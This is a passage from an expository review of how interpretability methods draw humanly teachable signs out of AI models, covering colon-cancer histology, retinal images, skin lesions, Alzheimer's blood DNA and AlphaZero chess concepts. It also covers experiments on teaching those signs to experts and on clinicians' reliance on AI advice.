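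The most interesting candidate for a new sign was a paler eyelid margin, which raised the predicted chance of poorly controlled diabetes. The panel linked it to disease of the eyelid's oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes. But the network had an AUC of only 0.70, below the minimum of about 0.8 that Lang and colleagues had set for a network worth explaining, so the description captures a weak signal at best. The next test would be to measure eyelid paleness in new, unaltered photographs and compare it with blood tests. Lang and colleagues offer the description as a hypothesis and say it does not justify screening by eyelid colour alone.

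They also report changes that the experts could see in the animations but could not describe or explain. A person might still learn to recognise such a change from examples.

Later work has used the technique with other generators. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) used diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, to alter retinal images from healthy to diseased and the reverse. It reports that realistic results depended on both the generator and the use of classifiers trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to an image. Better images make the experts' job easier, but experts still have to describe the sign in words.

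### Groups of similar patches

The best-developed example of a machine-found sign comes from colon cancer, and it began with real tissue instead of generated images. After surgery, doctors have to decide which patients need chemotherapy, but the stage of the cancer only partly predicts who will die of it. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on archived slides from the Medical University of Graz in Austria. The network learned from patches of tissue around each tumour to give higher scores to patients who died of their cancer sooner, and the researchers did not specify which tissue features it should use.

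The team tested the network on 1,239 other patients from the same period and 738 from later years. Its AUC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 in the first group and 0.69 in the second. Known risk factors, such as how deeply the tumour had grown, accounted for only 18% of the variation in the network's scores, so most of the variation came from something the pathology reports did not record.

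To find out what, the team used another network, which judges how similar two images are, to sort the patches into 200 groups. They measured how much of each patient's tissue fell into each group. These 200 amounts accounted for 73% of the variation in scores in the earlier patients and 80% in the later ones. Ten of the groups alone accounted for 57% and 61%.

Three pathologists described sample patches from those ten groups. One description begins with "out of focus regions", so the method can pick out scanning faults as well as features of the disease. The group with the highest average score (2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest) contained small clusters of tumour cells next to fat cells. The tumour cells were moderately to poorly differentiated, meaning they had lost much of their resemblance to normal tissue. Wulczyn and colleagues named this pattern the tumour adipose feature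 ("adipose" means fatty).

Fat lies outside the muscle of the bowel wall, so tumour cells beside fat might just be a sign that the tumour had grown deep, which pathologists already record. To check this, the team looked only at patients whose tumours had reached the same recorded depth. Both the network's score and the amount of the feature still predicted survival among them.

The team also tested whether people could recognise the feature. Two pathologists and three people without that training looked at 200 patches, half of which contained it. The pathologists classified 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches correctly, and the others 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. People evidently don't need pathology training to recognise the feature, at least when someone has already cut out the patch.

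### Pathologists score the feature by eye

In practice a pathologist has to search whole slides. L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, gave this task to two pathologists at a hospital in Monza, Italy, who used ordinary glass slides and a microscope. The pathologists studied examples from the Austrian archive and practised together on local cases. Then, without knowing who had survived, they separately scored the feature in 258 patients with stage II or III colon cancer as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

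The two raters gave the same score, out of four options, in 72% of cases. When the question was only whether the feature was widespread, they agreed in 90%. The feature was not widespread in most cases, so they could have agreed fairly often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappa values of 0.23 to 0.28 for a routine task, spotting cancer in small vessels on the same standard stain.

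After discussing their disagreements, the pathologists classified 63 patients as having the widespread feature. Within four years, 34 of those 63 had died of any cause (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). Some of this difference could reflect age or stage, so L'Imperio and colleagues also calculated hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, patients in one group are dying at twice the rate of those in the comparison group.

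| Comparison | Adjusted for | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several places or widespread, against one place or none | Stage | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
| Widespread, against none | Stage | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |
| Widespread, against none | Stage, age, sex, grade, tumour type, vessel invasion and location | 1.79 (1.14–2.81) | 2.19 (1.01–4.75) |

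The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no difference. Only patients with the widespread feature did measurably worse than patients without the feature. The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 0.91 for patients with the feature in one place and 1.00 for those with it in several places.

Adjusting for the other known risk factors barely changed the ratio for the widespread feature, so the pathologists had seen something those factors do not capture. The results for death from the cancer rest on only 36 deaths, and the last interval only just excludes 1. L'Imperio and colleagues say it would be useful to have more complete data on two of the most useful known markers, a defect in DNA repair and mutations in the gene *BRAF*. The repair status was missing for 67% of the patients. A hazard ratio also does not show how many patients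 should have their treatment changed.

Both pathologists helped write the study, and they trained together at one hospital. The result shows that two motivated specialists could learn the sign, but other hospitals would need to show that their pathologists can score it the same way.

### A sign that people had also found

Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes this work as the first, to the company's knowledge, to show that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The feature was less new than this suggests, because pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had noticed a similar one at about the same time without using a model. They found that patients did worse when tumour cells at the growing edge touched fat cells, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between, and named the sign SARIFA.

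Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, compared the two signs. They found direct contact between tumour and fat in 117 (67%) of 175 patches that the Austrian study had published as examples of its feature. The contact was present in all 25 of the patches most typical of the group and in none of 125 patches from outside the group. Some of the published examples without direct contact had a strip of other tissue between the tumour and the fat. In others, the supposed tumour cells were inflammatory cells or clusters of nerve cells that looked like cancer.

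They then examined 138 American patients whose tumours had no direct contact with fat. About a third had the broader machine-found feature, but their survival was not clearly worse. With so few patients, the analysis could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that "close to fat" was too loose a description and that the contact itself may be what matters. The people who named the group had described it accurately, but a group of patches that a network treats as similar need not correspond to a single biological process.

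Much more evidence now supports the stricter sign. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined data on 5,932 patients from seven groups. Patients whose tumours directly touched fat cells died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others, after adjustment for other risk factors (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). All the studies were retrospective and used stored slides, and some came from the group that proposed the sign. The results support the sign that people defined, but only indirectly support the one suggested by the network's patches.

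Other models have produced similar findings. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) studied more than 4,000 patients whose slides had been scored for risk by deep learning, and found that tumours in direct contact with fat were over-represented in the high-risk group. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023) grouped patches to predict whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, and one group showed mainly fat and inflammatory cells with an occasional tumour cell. That study used slides from the same Austrian archive, so its evidence is not fully independent. Reitsam and colleagues found direct contact between tumour and fat in only 11 of the study's 35 sample patches.

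### Reading a model's internal values

A description can also come from the values that a network calculates on the way to its answer. One method, which Yeh and colleagues review, tests an idea that people already have. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as coarse texture in the cell nuclei. They look for a direction in the network's internal values that separates the two sets, then check how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a diagnosis. This can show that a known property is relevant, but researchers can't use it to find a property nobody has thought of, because they have to choose the examples.

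A sparse autoencoder does not need such a list. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal values as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. People then look at what each feature responds to and try to name it.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, used this method on Pleiades, Prima Mente's model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from blood. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood, and Pleiades learned from the sequence of such pieces and the chemical marks attached to them. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

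Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that nine internal features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and that all nine closely followed the length of the DNA pieces. The researchers had expected the chemical marks to matter most, because earlier work had linked changes in them to Alzheimer's. Once they could describe the signal as length, they could test it without the model.

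The researchers calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 candidates in all, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful across repeated samples of the training data. A simple formula using only these 11 had an AUC of 0.78 in 25 people from a separate study. Formulas based on other signals had lower AUCs: 0.55 for the chemical marks and 0.54 for the types of cell the DNA came from.

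With 25 people, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 0.56 to 0.95 for length and 0.29 to 0.79 for the chemical marks, so the two overlap widely. Goodfire also warns that length may reflect how people collected the data rather than the disease. For example, if staff at one clinic left the blood standing longer before processing it, the DNA might have broken down further.

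Goodfire cites no independent confirmation of the finding and says that validation in larger groups is under way. The two companies cannot independently check each other's work, since Goodfire lists Prima Mente as a customer and its researchers worked inside Prima Mente's team. The link between DNA length and Alzheimer's is still a hypothesis, but it is specific enough for another laboratory to test with its own blood samples and without access to Pleiades. That makes it easier to check than the full model's output.

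### Does the description match the model?

People can nearly always find something to say about a set of images, but a convincing description may not identify the feature the model uses. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which 90% of the cats in an archive are white, 90% of the dogs are black, and a network classifies them entirely by colour. An expert who looked at the images with the highest "cat" scores might well describe pointed ears. That description would fit most of the images, but the ears would have no effect on the scores.

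Researchers can test whether a model relies on the property people have named by changing that property alone, or by finding cases where it appears without the properties that usually accompany it. To test the eyeliner explanation, they could photograph the same people with and without eyeliner and see whether the prediction changes. StylEx does something similar, but it changes one of the image generator's numbers rather than the eyeliner directly. If changing that number also slightly altered the colour of the eyelid, the panel might notice only the eyeliner.

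Nobody can add fat to a patient's tumour to see what a network does. Researchers can, however, build a simple model that receives only the named feature and compare it with the full one. Yeh and colleagues call the result completeness:

completeness = (accuracy from the named features − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full model − accuracy of guessing)

A score of 1 means that the named features predict as well as the full model, and 0 means that they do no better than guessing. The score can also be calculated from AUC, using 0.5 as the value for guessing. Wulczyn and colleagues report the AUC for their network and for the amount of tumour adipose feature alone, so readers can calculate the score from those figures.

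| Patients | Full network, AUC | Feature alone, AUC | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage II, earlier years | 0.680 | 0.645 | 81% |
| Stage II, later years | 0.663 | 0.634 | 82% |
| Stage III, earlier years | 0.655 | 0.629 | 83% |
| Stage III, later years | 0.655 | 0.682 | 117% |
| Both stages, earlier years | 0.698 | 0.661 | 81% |
| Both stages, later years | 0.686 | 0.682 | 98% |

One feature that people can describe predicted death from the cancer nearly as well as the whole network did. It did better in one group, but each AUC has a margin of error of several hundredths, so the differences between rows mean little.

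This does not prove that the network relies on the feature to the same extent. By the same calculation, age captures 80% of the signal in Poplin and colleagues' forecast of heart attacks and similar events (0.66 against 0.70), but it would do so even if the network did not use age. A second comparison addresses that problem by measuring how well the named feature predicts the network's own scores. For colon cancer, the ten most informative groups of patches together accounted for about 60% of the variation in scores, so the tumour adipose feature, one of the ten, cannot account for more than that by itself. The network evidently responds to much besides fat, although the rest adds little to its forecasts of survival.

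A low completeness score means that a description is incomplete, not necessarily that any part of it is wrong. Yeh and colleagues imagine a network that looks at several features, each with an independent 50% chance of being present, and answers "yes" if an odd number are present. Someone who knows all but one of the features can only guess the answer, so their list has a completeness of zero even though every feature on it matters.

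For the Alzheimer's model, the calculation would require the AUC of Pleiades in the same 25 people in whom DNA length had an AUC of 0.78. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades has an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, but this is a different measure for a different task.

The shares for colon cancer also come from a computer's count of the feature across every slide. A pathologist with a microscope will miss some of it and mistake other tissue for it, so the share a pathologist can pick up is probably smaller. L'Imperio and colleagues did not measure that loss, because they compared their pathologists' scores with survival and not with the network's scores for the same patients.

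## Experiments that teach experts a machine-found sign

Pathologists who can pick the right patches out of 200 have learned to recognise a sign. To find out whether a lesson improves their diagnoses, researchers have to test them before and after it. Even then, an improvement need not come from the sign. People may also do better because they have seen the images before, or because any lesson makes them look more carefully. Researchers can allow for this with a control group, which takes the same tests and a similar lesson that leaves the sign out:

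effect of the sign = taught group's gain − control group's gain

Only a few teams are known to have tried to teach people a machine-found sign, and most had no control group to show how much of any improvement came from the sign. For example, if readers taught the sign improve from 50% to 65% and control readers improve from 50% to 60%, the sign accounts for only 5 of the 15 points.

### Sun damage around a skin lesion

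Years of sunlight can leave rough patches on the skin called actinic keratoses, some of which turn into cancer. Doctors often mistake the brown ones for something else. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and their colleagues (2020) trained a network to sort magnified photographs of brown skin lesions into seven diagnoses, including actinic keratosis. They then used Grad-CAM to map which parts of each photograph mattered to the network's diagnosis. For actinic keratoses, the map's average value outside the lesion was 48% of its value inside, compared with 32% for the other diagnoses.

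The researchers concluded that the network was responding to sun damage in the surrounding skin. Dermatologists already knew that sunlight causes these lesions and damages the skin around them, so the only new lesson was to look at that skin when making a diagnosis. The researchers think people miss the clue because they habitually look at the lesion and ignore the background.

To test the idea, researchers gave a 30-minute introductory lecture to 189 fourth-year medical students who knew nothing about detecting skin cancer. The students then diagnosed 25 photographs, six of which showed actinic keratoses. Next, the lecturer told them to look for sun-damaged skin around these lesions, and they took the same test again. The share of actinic keratoses they diagnosed correctly rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, or from about two of the six to nearly three on average. Guessing among the seven possible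 diagnoses would give about 14%.

The overall results suggest that students did not improve simply by choosing "actinic keratosis" more often, at the expense of the other lesions. Accuracy on all 25 photographs rose from 55.2% to 59.1%, and the gain on the six keratoses accounts for 3.6 of those 3.9 points. The students therefore did about as well as before on the other 19.

A small loss of accuracy on the other lesions could still matter in practice, because actinic keratoses made up 24% of the test but only 3% (43 of 1,412) of the photographs in the main part of the study. Suppose the clue improves the diagnosis of keratoses by 14.8 percentage points but leads readers to misdiagnose an extra 1% of the other lesions. In the 1,412 photographs, they would get about six more keratoses right and 14 more of the other lesions wrong. The students' test was too small to rule out a loss of that size.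 Whether the clue would still be worth using depends on how much worse it is to miss a keratosis than to mislabel a harmless spot.

The experiment also had no control group. Weber and colleagues (2021) added one in a randomised follow-up with 124 readers. On these lesions, readers who learned the clue improved by 16.1 percentage points, 3.0 more than the 13.1 points gained by those who took a control tutorial. About 81% of the taught group's improvement therefore also occurred without the clue.

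The randomised trial suggests that most of the 14.8-point gain Tschandl and colleagues measured had little to do with sun damage. That figure includes everything that improved between the two tests. If the clue accounted for the same share of the students' gain as in the trial, it added about 2.8 points, or one extra correct diagnosis for every six students. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different readers and lessons.

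Even the 3-point difference is uncertain. If the readers' scores varied as much as the students' did, and the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way. The clue could then have raised scores by much more than 3 points, or not at all.

Weber and colleagues also found that accuracy across all diagnoses rose significantly only in the taught group, from 59.1% to 63.5%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If one group gained 4.4 points and another gained 3.5, each with a margin of error of 4 points, only the first gain would be statistically significant, even though the groups differed by less than a point. Showing that the clue helped would require a significant difference between the two gains.

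The clue's usefulness may also depend on where the photographs came from. The students' test drew on a collection of 1,511 photographs, including 928 from a clinic in Vienna where many patients have numerous moles and 267 from a practice in Queensland, Australia, whose patients typically have heavily sun-damaged skin. If most of the keratoses came from Queensland, sun damage would partly indicate which practice a photograph came from, as well as the disease. The clue would then work better on this collection than in a clinic where nearly everyone has sun-damaged skin.

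People gained more from seeing the network's output directly. In another part of the study, 302 readers, more than half of them qualified dermatologists, improved by 31.5 points on actinic keratoses when they could see the probability the network gave to each diagnosis. The comparison is loose, because these were not the people who took the lesson and they may partly have copied the network's answers. Still, one sentence about sun damage evidently conveys only a small part of what the network can contribute. The lesson's advantage is that readers can check the skin for sun damage themselves. When readers in the same study were given deliberately wrong probabilities, even the experts tended to follow them.

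### Sex differences in the retina

Before the Vancouver group trained networks on diabetic eyes, it tried to teach ophthalmologists to tell men's retinas from women's. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues divided the search for teachable features into four phases and tested each idea on new photographs.

They did this because some patterns appear by chance. A researcher who tests 40 useless measurements at the usual 5% level can expect about two to look significant. Delavari and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study by Yamashita's group, which tested about 40 measurements on one set of photographs without correcting for the number of tests.

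In the first phase, the researchers trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes from a public collection and from Vancouver General Hospital. It had an AUC of 0.66 on held-out photographs from the public collection and 0.73 on those from the hospital. The Google network had an AUC of 0.97, but it was trained on about 540 times as many photographs.

In the second phase, the researchers looked for ideas by examining saliency maps and using software to alter photographs until the network's output for "male" or "female" was as strong as possible. The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels, and the optic disc had sharper edges. In the "female" versions, the disc faded. The researchers turned these impressions into 14 hypotheses they could test by measurement, such as that men's vessels have more branches.

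In the third phase, they tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine showed a significant difference in the expected direction. In the fourth, they tested those nine on another 400 photographs. Five remained significant after correction for the number of tests, though two only barely.

The table shows how large the differences were. An effect size is the gap between the average man and the average woman, divided by the typical variation among people of the same sex. If d is the effect size and the measurements follow a bell curve, a person who could measure the feature perfectly would pick out the man from a random pair with probability

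P(correct) = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

| Feature | Effect size in 100 photographs | Effect size in 400 photographs | Pairs correct from this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel junctions in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | 58% |
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | 58% |
| Darker area around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | 57% |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | 56% |
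| More vessels in the upper quarter nearest the temple in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | 55% |
| Larger optic disc in men (not confirmed) | 0.71 | 0.12 | 53% |

The last column is calculated from the effect sizes in the 400 photographs. Every effect shrank in the larger set, some to about a quarter of their original size. Effects often shrink when researchers select the most promising results from a small sample, because some of those results looked large by chance. If the researchers had stopped after the third phase, they would have taught four features that the larger set did not confirm and greatly overestimated the effects of the other five.

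They then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Everyone saw 100 pairs, each with one man's retina and one woman's, and chose the man's. Participants then had a lesson of about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards, they judged another 100 pairs without feedback.

| Group | Before the lesson | During practice | After the lesson |
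|---|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| 31 non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Before the lesson, neither group did measurably better than guessing. The Google study had assumed this but not tested it. After the lesson, both groups were right about two times in three. Scores fell between practice and the final test, by 8 points in one group and 14 in the other, so practice scores with feedback overstate what people can do alone.

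This 66% is higher than the 54% that people averaged in Dieck and colleagues' online quiz after a tutorial on vessel angles, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Choosing between two photographs is easier than judging one, because each can be compared with the other. Under the bell-curve assumption, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs, which are closer to the task in a clinic, where a doctor sees one patient at a time.

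The test with pairs allows a direct comparison with the network, because AUC is the share of random pairs ranked correctly. The network's AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 mean that it ranks 66% and 73% of pairs correctly. Delavari and colleagues note that people performed about as well as the network, and say this is consistent with people having learned everything the researchers drew from it. But two observers can reach the same score using different cues, and results from networks trained on far more photographs show that the retina contains a much stronger signal.

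There is also some reason to think the learners used more than the five features. A perfect observer who combined those features would get about 65% of pairs right if the features were independent, and probably fewer in practice, because the numbers of junctions and branches and the total length of the vessels largely measure the same thing. The learners, judging by eye, scored 66%. They may have picked up something during practice that nobody had described, or the test photographs may have shown clearer differences than the 400 in the fourth phase. The estimates are too imprecise to choose between these explanations.

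The experiment cannot separate the effect of the description from that of practice, because it had no control group that practised on the same 50 pairs with feedback but never heard about the features. The non-experts cannot serve as that control, because they took the same lesson as the ophthalmologists. Repeating the test is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since people's scores had stayed close to chance over the first 100 pairs.

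The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no measurable advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of sexing day-old chicks, which seemed to require years of practice. Researchers identified a simple feature that distinguishes the sexes and explained it to novices, who soon did as well as the professionals. Such features may be hard to discover but easy for almost anyone to learn to use. People without pathology training were also about as good as pathologists at recognising the tumour adipose feature in patches that someone else had cut out.

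Individual talent also seems to have mattered little. With 100 pairs, chance alone would spread the scores of equally skilled people by about 4.7 points around the average. The actual spread after the lesson was 4.0 points among ophthalmologists and 3.7 among non-experts. The features probably limited the scores, in which case a more talented group would not have done much better after the same lesson.

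Doctors don't need to identify a patient's sex from a retinal image, because it is already in the notes. Delavari and colleagues chose this task because the labels are easy to obtain, and they say the method has yet to prove clinically useful. Their 2025 work on diabetic eyes moved closer to a medical use. The saliency maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. They suggest that among people with diabetic eye disease, women may be at greater risk of swelling in the macula, while men may be at greater risk of a form in which abnormal new vessels grow.

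That idea has reached only the second of the four phases. A map that separates men from women does not show which sex is more likely to develop a complication. Testing the idea would require measurements in new patients. The 2025 study also did not involve teaching clinicians anything.

### Chess ideas taught by example

Finding an idea that chess grandmasters have missed, and teaching it to them, is a harder test of whether a machine can teach experts something new. Grandmasters have spent their careers looking for better moves, while ophthalmologists had never had a reason to try to tell a patient's sex from the retina.

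*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their earlier chess paper, describes how the researchers found such ideas. AlphaZero learned chess without human games. To choose a move, it combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. The search ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. The researchers looked for a quantity in the network's internal values that was consistently higher along the preferred line than along the rejected ones.

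They represent each idea as a concept vector, a list of weights with one weight for each internal value. Multiplying the values in a position by their weights and adding the results gives the position a score for the concept. The researchers searched for the smallest list of weights that gave the preferred line a score at least as high as the rejected line's at every step:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …

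subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ holds the network's internal values t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ holds those at the same point in the rejected line. The optimisation minimises the L1 norm of v, which is the sum of its weights with their minus signs removed. This pushes most weights to zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the network's values. A list of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version must also require a gap between the two scores.

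Suppose the network had only three internal values and the required gap between scores was 1. After one move, the values are (4, 1, 3) in the preferred line and (2, 1, 4) in the rejected one. The weights (0.5, 0, 0) give scores of 2 and 1. The weights (0, 0, −1) give −3 and −4, which is also a gap of 1. The first set of weights has an L1 norm of 0.5 and the second a norm of 1, so the method selects the first. In AlphaZero, the layers the researchers searched have 16,384 values each, and the conditions cover many steps and several rejected lines.

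Many vectors found in this way represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To make new ideas more likely, the researchers started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, then applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether another machine could learn each candidate concept. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained the same early version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. The filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

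The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the basic patterns of internal values in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns could reconstruct its vector more accurately than the human patterns. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

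A concept that grandmasters already know can still pass the novelty filter if it is rare in their games. A player might understand an idea but avoid it as too risky against a human opponent. The experiment with the grandmasters therefore also tested the filter.

The four participants had all held world championship titles. In the first phase, each tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Each player worked on a different set of concepts, 13 in all, and nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

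In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent to advance a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance left the opponent's king less protected, so White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

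| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues report that the fourth player gained 6 percentage points, which fits a score of 7 out of 16 puzzles (44%), not 7 out of the 15 listed in their table. With either total, the player solved one more puzzle than before.

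The four players together solved only 11 more puzzles in the third phase than in the first, and five of those came from the player who had solved none in the first. Because the researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, a player could have drawn easier ones in the third. If each player's score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all four would rise one time in 16.

The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but changes in whole puzzles that follow this pattern must have a standard error of at least about 0.3. With that value, the average gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. The players probably improved, but by how much is very uncertain.

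The reason they improved is less clear. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second phase may just have prompted the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, but argue that elite players already do this and so are less open to such prompting. The researchers could have had a control group study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as they did with the machine student. Because so few players are this strong, it might have been more practical to have each grandmaster study some concepts and then attempt new puzzles from both those concepts and others. A general change of approach would not easily explain improvement on the studied concepts alone.

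The scoring is also a problem, because a puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. Players may have learned to predict AlphaZero's style without understanding why its moves work, while a player who found the right plan but chose a different move scored nothing. AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, so agreeing with it more often is probably a good sign, but the experiment did not test whether the players went on to win more games.

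None of the players received a description of what they were learning. The researchers roughly summarise the concepts but admit that their summaries may be incomplete, and that it is hard to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), a study of a different chess network, may help explain why. It found that the early layers of a grandmaster-level network represented human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but that this fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers. If a network's most useful calculations correspond poorly to the ideas people have names for, examples may convey them better than words.

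Doctors might learn in the same way from changes that experts can see in altered images but cannot describe. This is riskier in medicine than in chess, where a player who doubts an idea can test it by playing out the moves. A doctor who learns from 100 unexplained photographs could absorb a shortcut, such as the eyeliner that accompanied low haemoglobin in Lang and colleagues' work, without being able to say what it was. Describing a sign in words lets colleagues notice such a shortcut and object to it.

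### Whether the lesson lasts

A specialist needs to remember a sign for months and use it on patients. Tschandl and colleagues repeated their test in the same session as the lecture, and Delavari and colleagues tested people straight after the lesson. Neither team reports a later retest, nor do Schut and colleagues. No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 tests whether clinicians still recognise a machine-found sign after several weeks, or whether learning one changes what they do in practice.

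Recent teaching studies in radiology mostly don't test whether experts can learn a sign found by a machine. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a randomised experiment in which 12 trainee radiologists learned a standard system for classifying findings on breast ultrasound. Those who learned with a computer-aided diagnosis program scored 52 on average, those taught by an expert scored 54, and those who studied alone scored 38. This suggests that a program can teach nearly as well as an expert, although the groups were tiny. But radiologists had devised the system the trainees were learning, so the experiment provides little evidence about teaching signs that only a machine has found.

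Opportunities to practise would probably affect how well clinicians retain a new sign. An ophthalmologist who had learned the sex differences could guess every patient's sex and check the notes at once. A dermatologist would see actinic keratoses less often, but a biopsy could confirm the diagnosis within days. When outcomes take years to emerge, as when pathologists use a sign to predict survival, everyday work gives almost no feedback, so clinicians would have to practise on archived cases with known outcomes.

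## Experiments on how clinicians rely on AI advice

Most clinicians who receive an AI finding have not been taught the sign behind it. They see a probability or a mark on the image and have to decide how much to rely on it.

### Counting right and wrong advice separately

In the usual experiment, a clinician judges a case alone, sees the AI's advice and then judges the same case again. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies, nine of which used this design. Recording both judgements lets researchers separate two things that final accuracy combines: how often clinicians who were wrong at first accept correct advice, and how often those who were right at first reject wrong advice.

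Suppose a clinician and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Working alone, the clinician gets 70 right and the AI gets 80, and their errors are independent.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Clinician wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A clinician who always accepts the advice gets 80 right. One who could always tell which of the two answers was right would get 56 + 24 + 14 = 94, missing only the six cases in which both are wrong. Real clinicians fall somewhere else. If a is the share of the 24 cases in which they accept right advice, and r is the share of the 14 in which they reject wrong advice, then

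final number right = 56 + 24a + 14r

A clinician who tosses a coin at every disagreement has a = r = 0.5 and gets 75 right. If the clinician accepts advice more often but can't tell when it is right, a rises and r falls by the same amount, and the total climbs towards 80 but cannot pass it. Doing better than 80 requires discrimination, which means accepting a larger share of right advice than of wrong advice. Even a fair amount of discrimination gains little here. A clinician who accepts 75% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice gets 81 right.

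The target of 94 is also optimistic, because cases that are hard for a clinician are often hard for a network too. If each kept the same accuracy but both were wrong in 15 cases instead of six, choosing the right answer whenever either had it would give only 85 correct.

Asking for a first judgement may itself change the result, because people can be reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to. Some researchers therefore have clinicians read different cases with and without AI, or the same cases both ways, weeks apart. When answers are on an ordered scale, a clinician can move part of the way towards the advice. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, measures how far each final rating is from the true category and from the AI's suggestion.

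### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. Tschandl and colleagues looked for it among people diagnosing brown skin lesions. In the main part of their study, participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the network's probability for each of seven diagnoses. They changed 37.5% of the answers they were unsure of and 14.7% of those they were confident in. The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered.

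In a later part with 155 readers, the team rearranged the network's probabilities for some photographs to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The median reader gained 9.5 percentage points with the network's real output and lost 6.3 with the falsified output. Every experience group did worse with the falsified output, including the 14 readers with more than ten years of practice.

Wrong advice can lower accuracy only by changing answers that were right. If these readers started at about 64% accuracy, as in the main part, a loss of 6.3 points means they gave up roughly one right answer in ten. That is a real harm, but most readers who had the right diagnosis kept it.

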